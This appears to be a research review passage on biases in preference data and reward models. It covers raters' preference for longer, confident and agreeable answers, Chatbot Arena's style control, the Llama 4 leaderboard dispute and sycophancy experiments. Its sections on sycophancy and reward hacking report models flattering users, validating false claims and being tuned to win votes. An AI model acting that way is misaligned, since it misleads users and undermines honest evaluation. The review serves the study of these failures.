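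*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found only a small difference in length between chosen and rejected answers in Anthropic's public preference data. The chosen answers were longer by an average of 2.87 words, or 16 characters. Sample size cannot explain this result, because the training portion of the data has 160,800 pairs. The reported averages are 956 and 940 characters, but these appear to include the earlier conversation, which is the same for both answers in a pair. The difference is therefore a larger share of the final reply than those totals suggest, though still small.

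An average close to zero can result from opposing preferences that cancel out. This dataset combines judgments of helpfulness, where a fuller answer may win, with judgments of harmlessness, where a short refusal can win if the request is dangerous. Oprea and Bâra found that giving a reward model the length of each answer raised its accuracy from 72% to 75%, which suggests that length was related to people's choices.

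Differences in what the studies compared explain some of the apparent contradiction between their results. Raters' preference for longer answers is clearest in comparisons between many different models, where the models that write more may also be better. The preference is much weaker between answers from the same model, and raters prefer the shorter answer when the extra words are padding. Reward models, however, learn mostly from ordinary pairs, in which length and quality go together, and the label "chosen" does not record which of the two the rater preferred.

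### Style control on Chatbot Arena

A liking for length and formatting also affects public rankings of models. Chatbot Arena turns its votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, giving each AI model one score. In August 2024 the site introduced an alternative ranking with "style control", which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang described in *Does style matter?* It adds the style of the two answers to the usual formula:

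ln(odds that A beats B) = s(A) − s(B) + β × (style of A − style of B)

Style here means the length of the answer and the number of headings, lists and bold passages, each with its own weight β. The calculation estimates these weights and the models' scores together from the votes. If a model wins mainly when its answers are longer, the calculation attributes some of its success to length, and its score falls.

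Length had by far the largest weight. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked highly, dropped below most of the leading models of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On a selection of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first place with the latest version of GPT-4o.

The adjusted ranking is not necessarily more accurate. Like the PRISM regression, style control doesn't separate padding from useful detail, so a model whose answers are long because they contain more information loses credit it deserves. A model that rises under style control won more votes than its short, plain answers would predict, which is useful to know but doesn't prove that its answers are more correct.

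### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it in second place. But the version on Chatbot Arena was an "experimental" one that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. Users found its answers long, chatty and full of emojis.

LMArena, which runs the site, responded that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference. It published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons so people could judge the answers for themselves, and changed its rules for submissions. It also added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it placed about 32nd. Meta said it routinely experimented with customised variants.

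The drop of 30 places may overstate what a developer can gain by tuning a model for voters, because the experimental version may also have been better in ways its developers intended. Only Meta knows everything that differed between the two versions. Length, headings, lists and bold type account for at most a small part of the experimental version's success, since style control moved it only from second place to fifth. Style control did not count emojis or measure friendliness and enthusiasm. The earlier votes are also little help in judging the effect of emojis, since fewer than 1% of the answers in them contained any.

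## Preference for confident answers

A model can also change its tone without knowing more about the subject, for example by deleting "I think". Raters may score the more confident answer higher or overlook mistakes in it. Hosking and colleagues looked for both effects in 2023. At the time, they knew of no earlier work on how tone affects judgments of language models.

### How little factual errors count

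To learn what an overall score measures, researchers collected scores and error reports from separate groups of crowdworkers. One group rated answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The other marked whether each answer contained any of ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, and "inconsistency", meaning that the answer misreported something in the prompt. The separation mattered because people who had just searched an answer for errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely.

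The 900 answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four models wrote most of them, and people wrote the rest. A regression estimated how much the overall score fell when an answer contained each kind of error. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less.

This doesn't quite show that raters care little about facts, because the regression could use only the errors that crowdworkers reported, and they seem to have missed most of the factual ones. They also agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a chance-corrected scale) than about refusals (0.94), and this kind of noise shrinks regression weights. Whether raters miss factual errors or care little about them makes little difference to training. In both cases, a model that doesn't know the answer will be penalized less for inventing one than for declining to give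 one.

### Missed errors in assertive answers

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to change the tone of answers from five models. They told the models to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", in simple language, or in complex language. A baseline had no added instruction. As before, one group of crowdworkers scored quality and another marked errors, while a third group rated assertiveness.

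The instructions could have changed the actual number of errors in the answers, so the researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each kind of error. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which the researchers and the raters each found a factual error.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

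As the tone became more assertive, crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors and inconsistencies, while the researchers found more of both. Crowdworkers reported inconsistencies in 8.5% of cautious answers and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the researchers found them in 14.6% and 19.3%, respectively. A rater can catch many inconsistencies by rereading the prompt, so lack of outside knowledge can't fully explain the gap.

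Lack of time may be part of the reason. Crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 per pair of answers. At the median pay of just over £13 an hour, that left them less than three minutes to read both answers and check each for every kind of error.

The researchers' percentages come from 300 answers across five versions, or only about 60 per version. The published figures match 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 baseline answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance. A safer conclusion is that crowdworkers reported three times as many factual errors in cautious answers as in assertive ones, although the researchers saw no sign that the cautious answers contained more. Two other limitations are that the researchers knew what they were testing and that all the models date from 2023 or earlier.

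Another possible explanation for the missed errors is that crowdworkers disliked the cautious answers in general and therefore reported more factual errors in them, as they seem to have done with answers shown under the wrong prompt. The experiment can't distinguish this from a tendency to believe confident claims, but the ratings favour the assertive answer in either case.

### Assertiveness and overall quality

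Ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness and 0.53 with ratings of complexity. Different people rated assertiveness and quality, so the first correlation does not come from individual raters who liked an answer and then scored it highly on every scale. But the form used to rate assertiveness labelled the question "Persuasiveness" and asked how "assertive and persuasive" the response was. Persuasiveness is a merit in a product description, which was one of the three tasks, so part of the correlation is probably due to both ratings measuring quality.

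On average, the assertive instruction raised quality scores only slightly, while the cautious one produced the lowest-rated answers. Some of these answers deserved their low scores. For a prompt about how to make sloe gin, one model's answer under the cautious instruction contained a disclaimer about its limited knowledge of the drink and directions for making ordinary gin instead.

Llama 2 13B, a model trained with RLHF, seemed more assertive than Command 52B at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness faster than quality. The evidence is weak because the models differ in size, data and many other respects.

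### Dislike of doubt

If caution hurts an answer more than assertiveness helps it, raters may be avoiding doubt more than seeking certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues looked for this pattern in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) by searching the answers in four public datasets used to train a reward model for phrases of certainty, such as "I'm sure", and uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure" or "maybe".

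| Share of answers containing | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases of uncertainty | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Phrases of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Phrases expressing certainty and phrases expressing uncertainty were both slightly more common in rejected answers. In direct comparisons, annotators chose uncertain answers 8% less often than certain ones and 9% less often than plain ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty. But annotators also chose plain answers 9% more often than emphatically certain ones, so a preference for plain statements fits the data at least as well.

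The effect is small. Depending on how one reads "9% less often", plain answers won between 52% and 55% of their comparisons with uncertain ones, a score difference of 0.09 to 0.18. The difference for lists was 0.64, and words of caution had almost no weight in PRISM. No one adjusted for quality either, so annotators may have rejected some hedged answers because they were worse. When Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and those that expressed uncertainty 32%. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, as its name indicates, so some of the labels may not be human judgments.

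Experiments that vary the wording independently of correctness avoid this problem. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises two. Xu and colleagues (2025) gave people advice from GPT in a word game and found that they were more satisfied with plain advice than with advice that had added hedges or emphasis. Kim and colleagues (2024) added hedges to a model's answers in a search task. First-person hedges lowered participants' confidence in the model's answers and their willingness to act on them, but made participants' own answers more accurate. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on confidence or willingness to act.

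Kim and colleagues found that users ended up with more correct answers when the model hedged, but trusted it less. Trust is not the same as a preference judgment, and people did not rate the hedging model as less honest or less competent. Still, if users click thumbs-up for answers that inspire confidence, training on their ratings would favor the version that helped them less.

Reward models penalize hedging much more than human raters do. The one that Zhou and colleagues tested gave plain openings such as "It's" an average score of 4.03, those expressing certainty 0.82, and those expressing uncertainty −1.86. It scored these openings with no answer attached, so the results may not carry over to full answers.

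*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five reward models, four of them close to the best available, on complete answers in which only the opening was changed, to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. These results may not reflect human raters' preferences, because a reward model can exaggerate a slight preference in its training data and may also learn from AI judgments.

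### What readers infer from the wording

A model can seem certain without saying that it is. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people in the United States hard questions about capital cities, each with only the start of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on expressions of certainty, and chose to look up about 90% of the answers that began with doubt. Because participants had only the wording to go on, the experiment shows how they interpreted it but probably overstates its influence on someone judging a whole answer.

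In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well complete answers convey a model's uncertainty. They first recorded the model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". They then showed people each question and the model's answer with an explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct.

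People overestimated the models' accuracy, which may have been partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers picked similar numbers of questions at each level of model confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. A participant with a fair idea of how often chatbots are right on ordinary questions would have guessed too high.

A second measure, which doesn't depend on the overall level of trust, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' own confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, while people's confidence scored 0.59 to 0.60. The models' confidence therefore contained usable information about which answers were wrong, but their explanations conveyed little of it.

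In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their real confidence. People's confidence rose with each step, as expected, since people broadly agree on what phrases such as "probably" convey (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024, *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*). The instruction also sometimes changed the models' reasoning, so some of the lost confidence was a response to bad arguments and not to the hedge. For example, in a physics question about two carts that stick together, the "not sure" version wrongly suggested that the carts might move in different directions.

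Longer explanations also raised participants' confidence. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The extra text did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a nine-word statement giving only the answer and how sure the model was, a difference that could be due to chance. Few participants knew enough to check the content, so most had to trust text that looked informative.

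Extra detail can have the opposite effect when readers can check it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested how 210 people judged an AI's reply to an instruction to place a puzzle piece. Participants accepted 78% of wrong moves when the reply was generic, 57% when it described the move, and 36% when it also hedged. The description probably helps because readers can compare it with the instruction. In an exploratory version, the reply hedged only when the model's uncertainty passed a threshold, and participants accepted 50% of wrong moves.

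Hedges can also make people check answers less. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that users made fewer internet searches and opened fewer sources when an answer marked uncertainty separately for each relation it stated. They relied on the markings instead, which helps only if the markings are accurate.

### When preferring confidence is reasonable

Choosing the more confident answer makes sense when confident answers are more likely to be correct. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested this relationship in five recent open-weight models. They asked the models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2%.

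Suppose a rater compares an unhedged answer with a hedged one and can't check either. By these rates, the unhedged answer is right 59.8% of the time and the hedged one 36.0%. If the two are right or wrong independently, the chances are:

- only the unhedged answer is right: 0.598 × 0.640 = 38.3%
- only the hedged answer is right: 0.360 × 0.402 = 14.5%

When a rater compares a hedged answer with an unhedged one and exactly one is right, the unhedged answer is right 73% of the time. A rater who prefers the unhedged answer is therefore using real information about correctness, and a reward model that fits the resulting choices will add 0.97 to the reward for unhedged answers.

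Suppose wording is unrelated to accuracy, either because researchers added the hedges at random or because a model has learned to leave them out. The bonus of 0.97 for confident wording is then entirely error. A hedged answer whose content would win 70% of comparisons has an advantage of 0.85, but the confident answer's bonus leaves it 0.12 behind, so it wins only 47%.

Training a model on a reasonable preference for confident answers can lead it to drop its hedges, because that is the easiest way to earn the bonus for confidence. Zhou and colleagues used a points system that shows what users would lose. A user gains one point for relying on a correct answer, loses one for relying on a wrong answer, and scores zero for looking the answer up.

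| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unhedged | 495 | 334 |
| Hedged | 62 | 109 |

A user who relies on the unhedged answers and looks up the rest gains about 160 points. If the model deletes every hedge and the user relies on every answer, the gain falls to about 115, though the answers are no less accurate. The questions with missing details make these error rates higher than a user would normally see, but deleting the hedges would also lower the gain at normal error rates.

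Hedging was also only weakly related to accuracy in these models, since 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge. The wording distinguished right from wrong answers with a score of only 0.56 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. An unhedged answer deserves somewhat more trust than a hedged one, but not enough to justify the swing from 10% to 90% reliance in the experiment with capital cities.

People can learn how far to trust a model's wording if they find out which answers were right. In another version of that experiment, participants got feedback over 50 rounds. When confident answers were always right and hesitant ones always wrong, participants made the best choice 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. The wording was reliable again for the remaining 30, but this group made the best choice in only 86% of them. People who had instead seen five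 hesitant correct answers recovered to 98%. Each group started with only 25 people, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth, so the exact figures are uncertain. Annotators who never learn which answers were right cannot adjust in this way.

Fein and colleagues propose a ranking that would reward honest wording: unhedged correct answers first, then hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers, and unhedged wrong answers. Raters can apply it only if they know which answers are correct. A rater who can't tell will put unhedged answers above hedged ones throughout, which reverses the proposed order for wrong answers.

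## Preference for agreement and flattery

A rater who can't check an answer may judge it by whether it agrees with what they already think. A preference for agreement is harder to class as an error than a preference for length or tone, because a good answer often does agree with the user. If a user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the model should agree. The error is a preference for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when accuracy or sound judgment calls for something else. Measuring this error requires knowing whether the user was right, and much of the evidence lacks that information. It also matters whether the raters are annotators or users, since only users have a stake in the flattery.

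### Agreement in existing preference data

The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024), which analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that crowdworkers had chosen an answer, with the other features held equal.

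Matching the user's beliefs was the most predictive feature in the main analysis, ahead of sounding authoritative or empathetic. The effect was modest, since no feature changed the chance of a response being preferred by more than about six percentage points. A change from 50% to 56% corresponds to a score difference of 0.24, less than half the difference for lists in ordinary pairs (0.64). Truthful answers also had an advantage. When the researchers varied the set-up, matching the user's beliefs remained among the most predictive features but did not always rank first.

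Both the rank and the size of the effect for matching beliefs are rough. The figure adds together two features, one for beliefs the user stated and one for beliefs the user implied, which gives it an advantage over single features in the ranking. But the regression used a prior that most effects were close to zero, which shrinks all the estimates.

A larger problem is that the regression included no measure of whether the user's beliefs were correct. To address this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader that first judged the user's claim and then rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In tests, the grader agreed with human judges about 92% of the time on whether an answer was inappropriately agreeable. The researchers applied it to Anthropic's data, votes from Chatbot Arena,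 and Community Alignment, a set of comparisons by annotators in five countries.

In many pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. When they differed, people chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third, which correspond to score differences of about 0.36 and 0.10. The next table shows the percentage of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

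| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Wrong, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

People favoured agreement with a factual claim more when the claim was correct than when it was contested, so some of the overall preference for agreement is a preference for correct answers. The last row is the better test of sycophancy, and its results differ between datasets. Chatbot Arena voters, who were asking their own questions, strongly favoured answers that validated a wrong claim, while the annotators in the other two datasets showed little or no such preference.

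That pattern fits the idea that people with a stake are worse judges of agreement, but it is weak evidence. The researchers published any figure based on more than 100 pairs, and with only 100 pairs the margin of error would be about 14 points either way. The +23.4 probably reflects a real preference, but the true values for the figures beside it could easily be zero. An AI grader also decided which moral claims were wrong. The researchers did not adjust for the quality of the answers, and the two answers in a Chatbot Arena pair usually come from different models.

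Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that annotators generally like flattery and models learn it from them. They add that when a dataset is full of correct claims, its labels may favor agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded. The same problem arises with unhedged answers.

### Convincing falsehoods against corrections

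Sharma and colleagues also ran a test in which the user was always wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from a podcast on health fads and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common myths, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. In each prompt, a user stated the misconception and asked what the chatbot thought. One answer explained why the user was wrong, and another agreed and argued for the misconception. For example, when the user believed the sun looks yellow from space, the agreeing answer said that special filters in NASA's cameras make it look white.

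The researchers instructed the model to write these false answers, sampled 4,096 versions of each, and kept the version that a reward model scored highest. The test therefore measures how well raters judge the kind of falsehood that a capable, highly sycophantic model might write, which is harder than judging typical chatbot answers.

Five crowdworkers judged each pair without access to the internet. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The crowdworkers were not the users who had stated these beliefs, so their mistakes are weak evidence that people want to be agreed with. They more likely erred because they could not tell a good argument for something false from a good argument for something true.

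The reward model behind Claude 2, which learned partly from human judgments, made similar mistakes. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the false answer to the explained correction 45% of the time. It also preferred false answers to bare corrections, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me," 95% of the time. The 95% figure is less alarming than it looks, because a bare correction is a poor answer even when it is right.

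The 45% is also harder to interpret because the researchers ranked misconceptions as more difficult if Claude 2 rated them more likely to be true. Claude 2 is closely related to the reward model, so the reward model was likely to do badly on the hardest ones. A few of the misconceptions may be partly true, and Sharma and colleagues recommend more thorough fact-checking for a definitive test.

### Selecting answers with a reward model

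Best-of-N sampling is a simple way to see what a reward model favours. A language model writes N answers, and the one with the highest score from the reward model is selected. If the reward model gives higher scores to sycophantic answers, the selected answers should become more sycophantic as N increases.

Sharma and colleagues had a reward model choose among up to 32 responses per prompt from an early version of Claude. As the number of responses to choose from grew, the selected ones became less likely to adopt an answer the user had suggested or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But the reward model could have reduced sycophancy further, because it consistently picked less sycophantic responses when the researchers placed a user's request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation.

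They then made the task harder by sampling 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, a judge that always preferred the truth would still have chosen a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, because none of the sampled answers was truthful. Claude 2's reward model chose one about 75% of the time. So a truthful answer was available for about three-quarters of these misconceptions, and the reward model chose it in about a third of those cases. This is a severe test, since a rare truthful answer had to outscore the best of several thousand false ones.

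Two kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning: repeating users' mistakes and praising work more when users said they liked it. Repeating users' mistakes had become less common under best-of-N sampling with the same reward model, so the outcome depends on the method as well as the preferences. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings were not the only source.

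### People discussing their own conflicts

Experiments with users test something closer to flattery in the ordinary sense. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to recall a real conflict from their lives and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of them used a version instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified. They rated its responses 0.46 points (9%) higher on a seven-point scale than the other half did, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher. They also trusted it more, felt more strongly that they had been in the right, and were less willing to apologise or make amends.

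Another 804 people read about a fictional conflict, imagined themselves in it, and read one reply. Sycophantic replies had the same percentage advantages here. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds an experiment in which some participants were told that a person had written the reply. Participants still preferred sycophantic replies, regardless of who or what they believed had written them.

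The comparison chatbot in the live experiment was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", while the sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots do. The 9% is thus the advantage of a chatbot with a roughly normal level of agreement over one that condemns its user, and it is small for that comparison. If 0.46 points is a 9% increase, the condemning chatbot still averaged about 5 out of 7.

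It is also unclear whether participants in the live experiment were mistaken. The researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, and the critical chatbot condemned whatever the user described, so some of its lower ratings must have been deserved. The fictional conflicts are better evidence of error, because they came from an online forum whose users had judged the person to be in the wrong. Participants still gave the reply that said otherwise a higher rating, although their stake in these conflicts was only imagined.

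In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a milder comparison. In one experiment, 500 people described a personal situation and talked about it briefly with three unlabelled assistants. One supported the user's views, one questioned them, and one was neutral. To build the neutral assistant, the researchers used a second call to the model to remove validating language from each reply, because the model tends to validate users even when not instructed to.

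When asked which of the three assistants they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one. The published test statistic implies that the other two got 25% and 20%. If choices among three options follow the same formula as choices between two, the sycophantic assistant has a log-odds advantage of 0.78 over the second most popular, which is larger than the advantage of lists in ordinary preference data. As with edited pairs, the assistants differed in little else, so a fairly mild preference could decide many choices.

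Participants who chose the sycophantic assistant said more often than those who chose the challenging one that their choice understood them best, and they found it easier to talk to. They were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic assistant scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than the neutral one on emotional support and 0.73 higher on recognising the user's strengths. On practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was only 0.07 and could be due to chance. These users were choosing whom they wanted to talk to and did not misjudge the information they received, so their preference for feeling understood is not obviously an error.

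A developer who collects only helpfulness ratings may not be able to tell how much of a score came from comfort and how much from advice. Ibrahim and colleagues also had people talk to a sycophantic, neutral, or challenging assistant in 12 sessions over three weeks, mostly about questionable choices such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Throughout the study, users found the conversations with the sycophantic assistant more helpful than those with the other two.

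### More flattery than people already get

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether a model gains by agreeing with users more than current chatbots do, and neither found a gain.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. The default had no special instructions. The "objective" persona was told to judge claims on their merits and disagree respectfully where appropriate. The "soft" persona was supportive and gentle in its criticism, and the "hard" persona agreed with the user even against the facts. Two hundred people each discussed with one persona three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, and rated the persona on five-point scales.

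The table shows these ratings alongside how often each persona validated people who asked for advice or made doubtful statements, and how often it ended up with the correct answer to a factual question after a simulated user pressed it to change its answer. The last two columns give differences from the default.

| Persona | Validated the user | Correct after pressure | Satisfaction | Respect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
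| Objective | 50% | 82% | −0.64 | −0.78 |
| Default | 78% | 60% | – | – |
| Soft | 94% | 45% | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| Hard | 94% | 9% | −0.12 | +0.03 |

The objective persona was the best at holding on to correct answers, but it got the worst ratings, and participants trusted it less than the default. They did not know they were choosing a less accurate assistant, because the policy questions had no correct answers and the factual test took place without them. They did see the objective persona find fault with their opinions. About 14% of discussions with it ended with the participant less confident than before, compared with 4% for the default.

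Participants did not rate the soft or hard persona significantly differently from the default, but with about 50 people per persona, the experiment could have missed a small gain. The default was also already near the top of the scale, with an average satisfaction of 4.41 out of 5.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, provide a much more powerful test. They recruited 1,510 people in the United States, each of whom made 10 decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, estimating a tax bill, deciding how much of a sum to give to a stranger, and judging an economic policy. Most of the decisions affected participants' pay.

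Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then chose without help, and for others they talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes. The default chatbot had a short prompt to have a friendly conversation. The more sycophantic one had an extra sentence in its prompt, instructing it to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was. They also said whether they would like the same chatbot again, knowing that the researchers would act on some of these answers.

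The extra sentence changed the conversations considerably. The share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning rose from 62% to 77%, and it became more agreeable and more flattering in all 30 tasks. Participants liked the result slightly less:

| | Effect of more sycophancy | Effect of newer model (GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | −0.07 | +0.18 |
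| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Would use the same chatbot again | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

The effects of sycophancy are tiny, and the one on reuse could be due to chance. But the estimates are precise because they come from about 10,000 conversations. The 95% interval for usefulness runs from −0.10 to −0.03, and the interval for reuse has an upper limit of about +0.1 percentage points. The experiment therefore rules out even a small gain from the extra sycophancy, at least in decisions like these. Average ratings were about 3.5 out of 5, so they had room to rise if there had been a gain.

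The lower usefulness ratings also seem to have been correct. In tasks with a right answer, talking to the default chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version reduced them by less, although the difference was not always statistically significant. Participants rated this version as less useful even though it made them more certain of their decisions, which is the opposite of what a simple account of flattery would predict.

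Conlon and Schwardmann's default chatbot was already sycophantic, about as much as the average of 54 other models they tested. They suggest that companies may already offer roughly the amount of validation users want, and they do not claim that people dislike sycophancy as such.

### Penalties for disagreement and rewards for affirmation

The user experiments look contradictory until one compares the versions that each set against the other.

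| Experiment and topic | Less agreeable version | More agreeable version | Effect of the more agreeable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues: own conflicts | Condemned the user's actions | As affirming as commercial chatbots | Quality +0.46 (7-point scale) |
| Ibrahim and colleagues: personal advice | Neutral or challenging | Supported the user's views | First choice of 55% |
| Naveed and Fain: policy | Objective | Default | Satisfaction +0.64 (5-point scale) |
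| Naveed and Fain: policy | Default | Agreed even against the facts | Satisfaction −0.12, could be chance |
| Conlon and Schwardmann: decisions | Default | Encouraged the user's leaning | Usefulness −0.07 (5-point scale) |

Increasing a chatbot's agreement to about the usual level raised its ratings. When a chatbot already agreed that much, increasing its agreement further had no effect on its ratings or slightly lowered them.

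This may mean that people penalise disagreement more than they reward flattery. Naveed and Fain's results seem to support this reading, since moving from the default to the objective persona lowered satisfaction by 0.64 points, while moving from the default in the other direction did not raise it. But the objective persona both disagreed more than the default and validated people less (50% of the time instead of 78%), so participants may have missed the validation as much as they minded the disagreement.

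Of the experiments here, only the three-assistant one separates these two changes. Its neutral assistant neither agreed nor disagreed, so if people only disliked disagreement, they would have chosen it about as often as the sycophantic assistant and much more often than the challenging one. Instead, similar numbers of people chose the neutral and challenging assistants (the gap between 125 and 102 could be chance), and far more chose the sycophantic one. People therefore do reward affirmation in conversations about personal problems. The experiment does not rule out that they also dislike disagreement, because it counted only first choices, and many of those who chose the sycophantic assistant may have ranked the neutral one second.

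Diminishing returns from affirmation explain the results better than a special dislike of disagreement. Ratings rise when affirmation goes from none to the usual amount, but not when it increases further. Both explanations predict the same asymmetry around the default, but diminishing returns also explain the neutral assistant's low ratings.

How much people penalise a chatbot for disagreeing with them depends on how it expresses the disagreement. In the experiment with fictional conflicts, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in both a machine-like style and the style of a close friend. The published coefficients imply that the sycophantic reply's advantage in willingness to reuse the chatbot was 0.83 points in the machine-like style but only about 0.26 in the friendly one. Its advantage in moral trust, a rating of the model's honesty and goodwill, disappeared in the friendly style. The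 intervals are wide, and the one for reuse extends almost to no difference between the styles. Still, part of what people penalise seems to be coldness, which a model could avoid without changing its verdict.

An older test with a social chatbot supports this. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2022) compared three ways for the bot to respond to a user's likes and dislikes: always agreeing, asking for the user's reason before explaining why it disagreed, or disagreeing at first and then giving in. Users were more willing to continue the conversation after the first two than after the third, though likes and dislikes are an easy subject to disagree about.

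Very heavy flattery may fail because people notice it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones. With a gap that large, the sycophantic chatbot would get the higher rating about 95% of the time. But people may be less likely to notice sycophancy when a chatbot agrees with them about something that matters to them. Cheng and colleagues' participants mentioned objectivity and fairness about equally often for the sycophantic and the critical chatbot. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that people who discussed politics with chatbots saw sycophantic ones as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

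Agreement and flattery may also have different effects. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Sun and Wang in which agreement without flattery raised people's trust in an AI. In Conlon and Schwardmann's own data, the share of supporting arguments was a better predictor than flattery of how a conversation affected decisions. A model might therefore get higher ratings by selecting evidence for the user's opinion than by complimenting the user, and selective evidence is harder for a rater to spot.

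### Topic and stakes

The experiments also differ in topic. Participants clearly preferred affirmation when discussing their own conduct or relationships, but they gained nothing from extra affirmation when deciding how to invest or estimating a tax bill. People may want comfort about themselves and information about everything else. Some of Conlon and Schwardmann's results fit this explanation. Their participants were more eager to consult the chatbot on complex tasks and those with a right answer, and less eager to consult it on moral ones.

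But the experiments differed in both topic and the chatbots they compared. Those on personal problems compared affirming chatbots with critical or neutral ones, while the one on economic decisions compared a default chatbot with a more flattering one. None tested whether someone discussing a quarrel with a friend would want more affirmation than a default chatbot gives. Conlon and Schwardmann say that extra sycophancy might have stronger effects when the topic is tied to people's identity or self-regard.

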